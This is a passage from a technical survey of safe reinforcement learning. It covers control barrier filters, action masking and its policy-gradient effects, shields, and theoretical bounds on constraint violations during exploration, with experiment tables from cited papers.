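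Sun and colleagues prove that a trajectory starting from a safe state has no imaginary cost with the filter exactly when it has no violation without the filter. They leave the extension to expected values for future work, but when the expected maximum is exactly zero, the extension follows from the first section's argument about zero limits. The extension is harder when training ends with the expected maximum slightly above zero, because after its first uncorrected mistake the policy may enter states it never encountered with the filter on.

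The experiments covered nine tasks with two training runs each. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training. "Filtered TRPO" used the same filter during training but not the imaginary cost.

| Task | SCPO | Filtered TRPO, filter removed | S-3PO, filter removed | S-3PO, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
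| Point, 8 pillars | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.344 | 0.267 |

S-3PO clearly made the policy less dependent on the filter for safety. With eight pillars, the filter intervened about 0.02 times per step, compared with 0.35 for filtered TRPO. The policy's return was often lower than unconstrained TRPO's, by 22% on that task and 16% on the four-legged ant. With eight hazards, however, the policy was less safe without the filter than SCPO.

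The results do not support the general claim of zero violations during training. On the walker, S-3PO's cost was 0.267 with the filter on, higher than TRPO's 0.240 without one. The theory assumes a robot that can accelerate and turn as required, which a two-legged one may not be able to do. Even with eight pillars, where the final training cost rounds to zero, the reported average over all of training is 0.0002 per step. Over six million steps, that would amount to about 1,200 steps of contact.

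### Training with a filter and deploying without it

A filter at deployment needs computing time and accurate sensor readings, which are scarce on a walking robot. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a barrier only in the training simulator. There, a filter corrects unsafe actions that the policy proposes, and an added reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that meet the barrier condition. They argue that the two complement each other, because the policy may come to depend on the filter if trained with it alone, and the reward term alone does not prevent unsafe actions.

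To keep training fast, the filter uses a simplified model in which the robot directly chooses its velocity. The correction then has a short formula from continuous time, which Yang and colleagues apply in a simulator with steps of length $\Delta t$. They prove that

$$\psi(s_k) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,\psi(s_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

where $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest error from treating the barrier as linear during a step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. Suppose a robot must stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 m and can move at up to 1 m/s. With $\psi$ equal to 1 minus its squared distance from the centre and $\alpha = 1$, the bound allows it to leave the circle by about 5 mm with steps of 0.01 seconds and 5 cm with steps of 0.1 seconds.

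A real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, running a policy trained with the method, avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Policies trained without the method failed under the same commands. This is good evidence that behaviour a policy learns from a barrier can transfer to hardware. However, the theorem covers the simplified model with the filter in place, so its guarantee does not extend to the full robot without the filter.

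The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three ways to combine barriers with learning: filtering only at deployment, filtering during training, and filtering during training while also teaching the policy through barrier margins or penalties for corrections. S-3PO and CBF-RL belong to the last group. The book recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it would assign outcomes to actions the robot never took. This advice applies only when the filter is part of the policy rather than the environment.

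Keeping a filter at deployment can leave the system stuck at points other than its goal, as *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports. For example, suppose a robot always heads straight for a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of the motion that would hit the wall, so the robot slides along until it is directly opposite the goal and stays there. A policy can learn to go around the wall if it trains with the filter, but not if the filter is added only at deployment.

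### Learning the barrier itself

All the methods above start with a barrier or index that a person designed. For a complicated robot, a neural network can learn $\psi$ instead. A typical loss has three parts. The first penalises negative values in states labelled safe, and the second penalises positive values in states labelled unsafe. The third penalises violations of the barrier condition:

$$\max\left\{0,\ (1-\eta)\,\psi(s) - \max_a \psi(s')\right\}.$$

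The third part distinguishes a barrier from an ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe states. Suppose the car is labelled safe at 8 m from the wall and 10 m/s because it has not hit anything yet. A classifier can fit that label, but a barrier that is positive there must break the condition somewhere on every path to the wall, so the loss pushes the boundary back towards the true stopping distance. Because the labels and the condition then conflict, designers often leave states near the boundary unlabelled.

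The labels can come from several sources. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that learns barriers from expert demonstrations, trains neural certificates for groups of robots, and refines existing barriers with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) concerns barriers that take the action as a second input. These can rate an action without a model that predicts the next state, as the safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$ does in reachability methods. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work from 2025 and 2026 includes neural barriers that account for their own uncertainty and filters that combine barriers with model predictive control.

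Learning a barrier saves design work, but the simple proof at the start of this section no longer applies. That proof requires the barrier condition to hold in every state of the safe set, whereas training checks it only at sampled states. If the condition fails anywhere near the boundary, the system can leave the safe set, so a low training loss does not establish safety without separate verification.

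## Removing forbidden actions from the policy's choices

The filters in the last two sections let the policy propose any action and then replace it if it is unsafe. When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the designer can instead remove the forbidden ones before the policy chooses. An action mask does this by giving them zero probability. The agent then carries out the action it sampled, so the aliasing problem does not arise.

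Masking also keeps the agent from wasting experience on forbidden actions. The strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, and most of them are invalid at any given moment. Without a mask, an agent would spend much of its early training learning which actions are invalid.

### How a mask changes the gradient

A policy network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $l_a$ into probabilities. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$ and 0 if it is forbidden. The masked policy is

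$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{l_b}}.$$

In practice, programs replace each forbidden action's logit with a large negative number such as $-10^8$, whose exponential the computer rounds to zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four equal logits. Suppose the third action is forbidden, and the agent samples the first action and receives a return of 1. The gradient of the log-probability then determines how each logit changes:

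| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gradient with a mask | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

The zero gradient follows from the general formula. If the agent samples action $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a \mid s)}{\partial l_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=a] - \pi'(j \mid s).$$

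A forbidden action $j$ is never the sampled one and has zero probability, so both terms are zero.

The result is still a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem holds for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in the network's parameters $\theta$. In a given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. So $\pi'$ is a differentiable policy, and because the agent acts according to $\pi'$, the theorem gives

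$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The argument requires a mask that depends on the state but not on $\theta$.

### Masks and penalties compared

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which a worker had to harvest resources and carry them to a base. At each step the agent chose a unit, a type of action and its parameters. Usually only two units could act, so a random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

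The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four random seeds. The table gives the average final return and, in brackets, the share of training needed to reach a return of 40. The penalty row shows the best of four settings from 0 to −1.

| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.0 (9%) | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (18%) |
| Penalty | 40.0 (14%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
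| Mask when sampling only | 59.6 (12%) | 40.0 (14%) | 40.0 (31%) | 38.5 (49%) |
| Mask in training, none in the test | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most penalised agents learned to avoid invalid units but harvested almost nothing. Masked agents found their first reward within 400 steps, or two episodes, while penalised agents on these maps took between about 2,000 and 17,000 steps. Huang and Ontañón's figures show the masked agents' training time doubling from the smallest map to the largest, although they put it at roughly 12% on every map. The increase is still small given that the number of positions to choose from grew 36-fold.

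The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still pick invalid parameters. Invalid moves in μRTS achieve nothing, so removing them cannot lower the best possible return, whereas in most safety problems a mask may remove actions that would have earned more.

### Why training without a mask is slow

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that training without masks suppresses valid actions as well as wasting samples. In a dungeon game, "descend the stairs" is invalid in most states, so training lowers its logit. Because all states share the same network, the logit also falls at staircases the agent has not reached yet.

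Suppose the updates have lowered the action's logit at the staircase by a total of $K_T$ after $T$ steps, and that all $n$ actions started with equal logits. Softmax gradients leave the sum of the logits unchanged, so the sum of their exponentials cannot fall below its starting value. The action's probability is therefore at most

$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, guarantees only a tiny minimum action probability. With a maximum reward of 1, a bonus weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

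The theorem assumes that an invalid action is always worse than the best valid one. This assumption is not quite enough, because a policy gradient compares each action with the policy's average. If two valid actions are worth 1 and −10 and the invalid one is worth 0, a uniform policy averages −3, so the gradient raises the invalid action's logit. The assumption also excludes an important safety case, where a forbidden shortcut earns more than any permitted action. Training without a mask makes the policy more likely to take such a shortcut.

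The predicted effect appeared in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, while with a mask it stayed at roughly 50% or more. But the agents without masks largely recovered. With the largest network, their final return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents, so suppression mainly slowed training.

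### Sampling with the mask but learning without it

A programmer can easily apply the mask when the agent samples an action but forget it when computing the update. Let $Z(s)$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy $\pi$ gives to permitted actions. For a permitted action, $\pi' = \pi/Z$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log Z(s).$$

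The extra term is the same for every sampled action. With exact advantages, it averages out in the first update and only adds noise. But PPO uses each batch of data for several updates and weights every sample by an importance ratio, the action's new probability divided by its old one. The correct ratio is

$$\frac{\pi'_{\text{new}}}{\pi'_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{new}}},$$

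and the faulty version leaves out the last factor.

In the example with four actions, suppose an update lowers the forbidden action's unmasked probability from 0.25 to 0.1 and raises the other three to 0.3 each. The agent still samples each permitted action a third of the time, so the correct ratio is 1. But the unmasked ratio is already 1.2, and with this experiment's settings, raising it further does not improve PPO's objective.

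In the μRTS experiment, successive policies differed far more with this version than with any other. It still reached high returns, and on the smallest map it learned to harvest resources on the far side. But on the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

### Shields and the danger of checking one step ahead

In a game, the rules determine the mask. In industrial planning, a designer can write it from expert knowledge, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) proposes. For safety, the mask must also rule out actions whose harm comes later.

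Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute such a mask, which they call a shield. The designer supplies a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events, and a coarse model of what the environment can do. In their example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank:

- The tank must never run dry or overflow.
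- An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second.
- After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

A mask that checks only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can reach at most 99 by the next second. The agent then has no permitted action, because keeping the valve open may overflow the tank and closing it breaks the three-second rule. A standard implementation may not report the problem. If every logit is $-10^8$, the softmax gives all actions equal probability, and the agent samples a forbidden one.

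The shield avoids this by treating the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the agent chooses the next action. The program works backwards from the violations, as in the computation of the feasible set, to find the set $W$ of game states from which the agent can obey the specification whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if the next game state is certain to be in $W$. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which also record how long the valve has kept its setting. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres.

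Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A shield built from a coarser model therefore forbids more actions. The guarantee holds only while the environment stays within the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction treats the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

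They tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving task, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents obeyed the specifications and performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and each reported shield took at most two seconds to compute. However, most of these tests provide little direct evidence about masking, because the shield replaced unsafe actions after the agent had chosen them.

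### Masks for continuous actions

A continuous action, such as a motor's thrust, can take infinitely many values, so the forbidden ones can't be removed from a list one by one. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose three masks for the case where the permitted actions form a convex set, meaning that every action on the straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted.

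**The ray mask** shrinks the whole action space towards the centre $c$ of the permitted set:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{perm}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{perm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the permitted set and of the whole action space. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted ones between −0.2 and 0.6, so the centre is 0.2. The mask maps 1 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.4. Projection would return 0.6 for both. The price is that the ray mask also changes actions that were already permitted.

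Because each proposal leads to a different action, the gradient of the original log-probability is correct here, unlike in discrete masking. The program must find the centre of the permitted set, which can be difficult. Walter approximates the centre by expanding a simple shape inside the set or by taking the midpoint of a line through the set.

**The generator mask** describes the permitted set as $\{c + G\beta\}$, where the columns of the matrix $G$ are the generators and every component of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The policy chooses $\beta$. If there are more generators than action dimensions, different choices of $\beta$ can produce the same action, so aliasing occurs again.

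**The distributional mask**, the direct counterpart of a discrete mask, sets the policy's density to zero outside the permitted set and rescales the rest. The program samples from this distribution with a random walk inside the set.

The experiments compared these masks with plain PPO and with a filter that replaces each forbidden action by a random permitted one. The returns are averages over ten training runs, and computing time is relative to plain PPO:

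| Method | Reaching a goal | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested | about 170 |

On the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as any mask. The masks had a clear advantage on the goal-reaching task and on the walker, whose total motor power was limited. More than 92% of the walker's possible actions broke this limit and ended the episode, so plain PPO learned nothing useful. Without the limit, plain PPO earned slightly more reward than the ray mask.

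The distributional mask's gradient should include the term for $Z$, which here is an integral over the permitted set. Stolz and colleagues treated that integral as a constant because its gradient was too hard to compute, the same omission as in the faulty discrete version. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) concludes that using the original distribution's log-probabilities severely degrades performance, and reports significant gains on three benchmarks from more accurate estimates.

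All three masks require the set of allowed actions to be convex, so if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the designer must rule out one side. *CAMEL* (2025) addresses a different limitation, that designers may not know exactly which actions to exclude. A language model proposes the bounds, and the agent trains both with and without them. This can guide exploration but does not enforce a constraint.

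### Masks learned from data

A policy can come to depend on a mask, as it can on a filter. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, agents on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of up to 200 steps. The agents trained with a mask still earned more reward than those trained with penalties on every map except the smallest.

If the true mask is available only in the simulator, a network can learn to predict it. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a classifier alongside the masked policy, giving more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. These are the Craftax returns with the largest network:

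| Training | Return with true masks | Return without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and standard classifier | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and weighted classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss from using predicted masks, but this compares the masked agent's 43.2 with the result of an agent that never had a mask. The masked agent reached 48.8 with true masks, so replacing them with predicted ones lowered its result by 11%. The classifier that predicted the masks was 99% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over the 43 actions, it would mislabel an action about every two or three steps. In a game this may only waste a move, but a safety mask with the same error rate would regularly permit dangerous actions.

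*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents a method that needs less supervision. In one task, the agent fills in a Sudoku that it sees only as an image. The designer supplies the rules, and a network learns to translate the image into statements such as "position (1,1) contains a 1". The network's training labels record only whether a move broke the rules. The method then masks every move that the rules forbid under the most likely translation. This substantially reduced violations during training but could not eliminate them, because the network learns from violations and can misread an image.

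Learned masks can also account for consequences beyond the next step. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) applies them to robots that switch between several learned controllers. A behaviour tree is a set of rules that selects a controller for the current situation, for example to grasp an item, move it or put it down. A controller trained only on its own task may undo earlier progress, for instance by dropping the item on the way.

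A progress constraint requires each controller to stay within its own stage or move on to a later one. If every controller also finishes its stage in finite time, the whole task succeeds in finite time. To enforce the constraint, Rietz and colleagues train a safety critic with Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation and mask the actions it rates as infeasible. In a small navigation task, an agent that stepped onto a slope always slid into an unsafe region. The critic learned to mask the step onto the slope, which a check of only the next state would have allowed.

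They then simulated a warehouse robot with 6,250 discrete actions, working near a forklift whose movements it could not predict. Each method ran 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Task completed | Episodes with a dropped item | Episodes with a forklift safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraint, mask added after training | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
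| Penalty, mask added after training | 82% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Mask during and after training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

With the mask, the robot stopped dropping items, which depends on its own grip, but it still committed violations near the forklift. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may be insufficient for a reliable critic. The critic's discounting may also contribute to these violations, because it makes the critic count as feasible some states from which a violation is unavoidable.

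Adding the mask only after training cut the unconstrained agent's success rate from 78% to 44%, because its controllers relied on actions that the mask ruled out. The penalised agent had already learned to avoid most of those actions and lost only one percentage point.

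## Whether an agent can learn without ever violating the constraint

A network can learn to mask a dangerous action only from data on where that action leads, and the agent often collects this data by causing the harm. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether an agent can avoid this. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm satisfies a limit at every step of every training episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) calls zero violations impossible for an agent that starts without knowledge of its environment. Both claims are correct because they start from different assumptions.

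### Two environments that look the same

Suppose an agent has a safe action A, which earns 0.5 per episode, and an action B that it has never tried. B is safe and earns 1 in a harmless world, but violates the constraint in a harmful world that is otherwise identical.

Until the agent tries B, its observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so it tries B with the same probability in both. An agent that never violates the constraint in the harmful world therefore never tries B in the harmless one, where it loses 500 units of reward over 1,000 episodes. An agent that tries B at some point with probability $p$ violates the constraint in the harmful world with probability $p$ and loses at least $500(1-p)$ units on average in the harmless one, so no algorithm can make both the probability of a violation and the average loss small.

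An agent that knows no safe action cannot guarantee that even its first step is safe. Suppose one of two untried actions is harmful and the agent cannot tell which. Any rule for choosing between them will pick the harmful action with probability at least one half in at least one of the two possible cases.

The argument fails if the agent can learn about B without trying it. Suppose a motor setting $a$ between 0 and 2 has cost $\theta a$, the limit is 1, and the designer knows that $\theta$ is at most 2. Every setting up to 0.5 is then safe. A setting of 1 is safe if $\theta = 0.5$ and unsafe if $\theta = 2$, but the agent can distinguish these cases by measuring the cost at 0.5, which is safe in both. If measurements show that $\theta$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent can safely use settings up to 1.1. This works because the cost is linear in $a$ and intermediate settings exist. If the motor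 had only the settings 0 and 1, the agent would again have to risk a violation to learn whether 1 is safe.

The zero-violation methods in earlier sections all rely on prior knowledge or data. A shield needs a model that covers everything the environment can do, and the implicit safe set algorithm needs an exact simulator. RL-CBF needs a valid safe set and a partly known model, and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer needs a set of recorded steps.

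### Starting from a known safe route

Shi and colleagues study episodes of $H$ steps in which the cost of every transition must stay below a limit. The agent receives noisy cost measurements. Costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, but the weights are unknown.

An earlier algorithm by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang needed a known safe action in every state. Shi and colleagues also allow states from which a violation is unavoidable. Their agent must know one safe policy, all the states that policy can reach and the costs along the way. It must also know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. The agent could end up in an unsafe state if its list of next states omitted that state, and it might avoid the best action forever if the list included an unsafe state that can't follow that action.

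The algorithm first repeats the known policy for a number of episodes. It then adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated cost and works backwards from the last step, as when computing the feasible set. It permits an action only if every possible next state satisfies the limit with the margin included and has a permitted action. Because this restriction slows learning, the algorithm gives a bonus to permitted actions that could resolve uncertainty about costs.

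The regret is the total return the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. With high probability,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right] = \tilde O\left(\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The slack $\Delta_c$ is the limit minus the highest cost on the known route, with a further deduction for how much the cost can vary between outcomes of the same action.

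Slack matters because an agent that starts near the limit can move only slightly away from its known behaviour, and small changes are hard to measure through noise. Shi and colleagues prove that any safe algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt{K}}{16\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case, if $K$ is large enough. With $H = 10$, reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the second term from 42 to 4,167. They put the gap between their two bounds at a factor of about $H^2\sqrt{d}$, but for long runs the upper bound is larger by a further factor of $1/\Delta_c$.

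The regret bound also requires star convexity, which provides the intermediate options that the motor with two settings lacked. It further assumes that similar choices bring similar rewards and lead to similar situations later. Without this second assumption, a route almost the same as the best one could earn much less.

### Learning without a safe start

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the known safe policy. They assume that every state has some safe action but do not tell the agent which one. Since violations are now unavoidable, they bound the total:

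$$\text{Violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left\{g_h(s_h^k,a_h^k),\,0\right\},$$

where $g_h$ is positive for a forbidden action. A safe step cannot offset an unsafe one in this sum.

The algorithm deliberately assumes the lowest cost consistent with the data, so it treats an action as safe until the data show otherwise. It then picks the action with the highest estimated return minus a penalty for estimated violations, where the penalty's weight is at least $k$ in episode $k$. The agent therefore tries actions whose safety is uncertain early on and uses what it learns to avoid violations in later episodes.

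For linear costs, Wei and colleagues prove

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \tilde O\left(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\right), \qquad \text{Violation}(K) = \tilde O\left(H\sqrt{dK}\right).$$

They also construct a problem in which every algorithm has an expected violation of at least order $\sqrt{HK}$. The upper and lower bounds match in $K$ but not in $d$ and $H$. The square root comes from measurement error. After $n$ noisy samples, a cost estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent may keep choosing an action that exceeds the limit by that much. Summing $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $K$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt{K}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes multiplies the total violation by ten, while the average per episode falls to a tenth.

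In a test on a slippery 10×10 grid with hazards, the algorithm earned about as much reward as an unconstrained learner, with a much lower constraint cost. A standard method for long-run constraints made little progress.

The constraint is weaker than its name suggests, because $g_h$ is the mean cost of an action in a given state. If hitting a hazard costs 1 and every other outcome costs −1, an action with a 5% chance of hitting a hazard has a mean cost of −0.9 and counts as safe.

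### When the total violation stays bounded

Xiong and colleagues also start without known safe actions. They assume only that some policy can avoid all unsafe states from the starting state, not that every state has a safe action. A state $s$ is unsafe if its cost $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and each visit to it adds $c(s) - \tau$ to the total violation.

Their agent initially treats every action as safe. It records each next state it encounters and reruns the backward computation before each episode, so its estimate of the dangerous region grows as it learns. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T = HK$ steps in total, the violation is at most

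$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2\right).$$

The second term covers surprises, in which an action leads to a next state that the agent has not yet seen it lead to. There can be at most $S^2AH$ surprises, and each can spoil up to $H$ steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the term is 16 million before any constants. Since no step can add more than 1, an episode can add at most 20, so the bound is not useful until the agent has completed at least 800,000 episodes.

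If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap $C_{\text{gap}}$, the first term becomes $S/C_{\text{gap}}$, and the total grows with $T$ only through logarithmic factors. The agent needs roughly $1/C_{\text{gap}}^2$ visits to recognise a state that exceeds the threshold by exactly the gap as unsafe, and each visit adds $C_{\text{gap}}$ to the total.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose expected regret is at most $HK/24$ on every problem must have an expected violation of at least order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problem. The condition on regret excludes agents that stay safe by refusing to explore. This result is consistent with the bounded total, because the difficult problems must have gaps that shrink as $T$ grows. Most of the long-run violation therefore comes from states barely over the threshold. The bounded total applies to collisions, because they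 are easy to recognise.

In experiments, the agent's reward approached that of the best safe policy, while algorithms for expected-cost constraints learned policies with low average violation.

### Finite exposure to unsafe actions

Castellano and colleagues obtain a finite bound using a yes-or-no damage signal. They begin with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among machines and its choices do not affect later rounds. A machine is unsafe if it can cause damage, and the agent discards it the first time it does. Safe machines never cause damage, so the agent never discards them.

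Exposure counts every use of an unsafe machine, whether or not damage follows. If unsafe machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, the expected exposure is at most $\sum_a 1/\mu_a$. Suppose three of ten machines are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%. Expected exposure is then at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 uses. There are at most three damaging events, because each one removes a machine. If the agent picks uniformly among the remaining machines, it finds all three unsafe ones within 1,270 rounds on average.

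As with the damage thresholds in the section on safety budgets, the agent cannot tell when it has finished unless it knows how rare damage can be.

Discarding a machine after one failure is too strict if the designer tolerates a damage probability up to $\mu$. The agent then runs a statistical test on each machine, which compares a damage probability of $\mu$ with one of $\mu - \varepsilon$. The expected number of uses before it discards an unsafe machine is at most

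$$1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\text{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)},$$

where kl measures how easily data distinguish the two probabilities. The test wrongly discards a machine with damage probability $\mu - \varepsilon$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 146 uses with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and about 1,180 with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Faster detection therefore means a wider range of machines for which the test gives no assurance, or more good machines lost.

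In a full decision problem, damage may occur several steps after the mistake. If $L$ is the longest such delay and every possible transition has probability at least $\rho$, barrier learning finds all unsafe state-action pairs within an expected

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

samples. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, this is about 1.4 million, although Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. At most 400 of these samples can cause damage, since each damaging event rules out one pair. The theorem assumes that the agent can sample any pair at will. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot would have to be placed in every state, including the doomed ones.

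### Expanding a set of safe policies

For robots with continuous states, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. The agent is given the cost function and learns the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process. ActSafe assumes that the dynamics and costs change smoothly, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the designer knows a bound $B$ on the complexity of the dynamics.

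The program computes a pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi')$ for each safe policy $\pi'$, using the worst model consistent with the data. It adds a new policy $\pi$ to the safe set if

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ bounds how much the expected cost can change between the two policies. The agent first runs the safe policies that should teach it most about the dynamics. As the uncertainty shrinks, $P_n$ falls and more policies qualify. Only later does the agent pursue reward.

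With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs has an expected episode cost of at most $d$. After finitely many episodes, it finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by such expansions. The required number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no cost during training. A version that used only the average model reached a higher reward but incurred costs. For robots controlled from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and allowed 200,000 initial steps without a safety requirement. After those steps, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods, but it still had some.

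*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., May 2026) addresses a gap between ActSafe's theory and its implementation: the theory uses the worst model, but finding it is generally intractable, so programs approximate it. The paper's method, SBSRL, draws $M$ random models and requires each policy to satisfy a tightened cost limit in all of them. The policy must also visit sufficiently uncertain situations, and exploration ends when no safe policy can reach any.

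The guarantee holds if at least one sampled model is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. For $d_x$ state variables, this has probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)},$$

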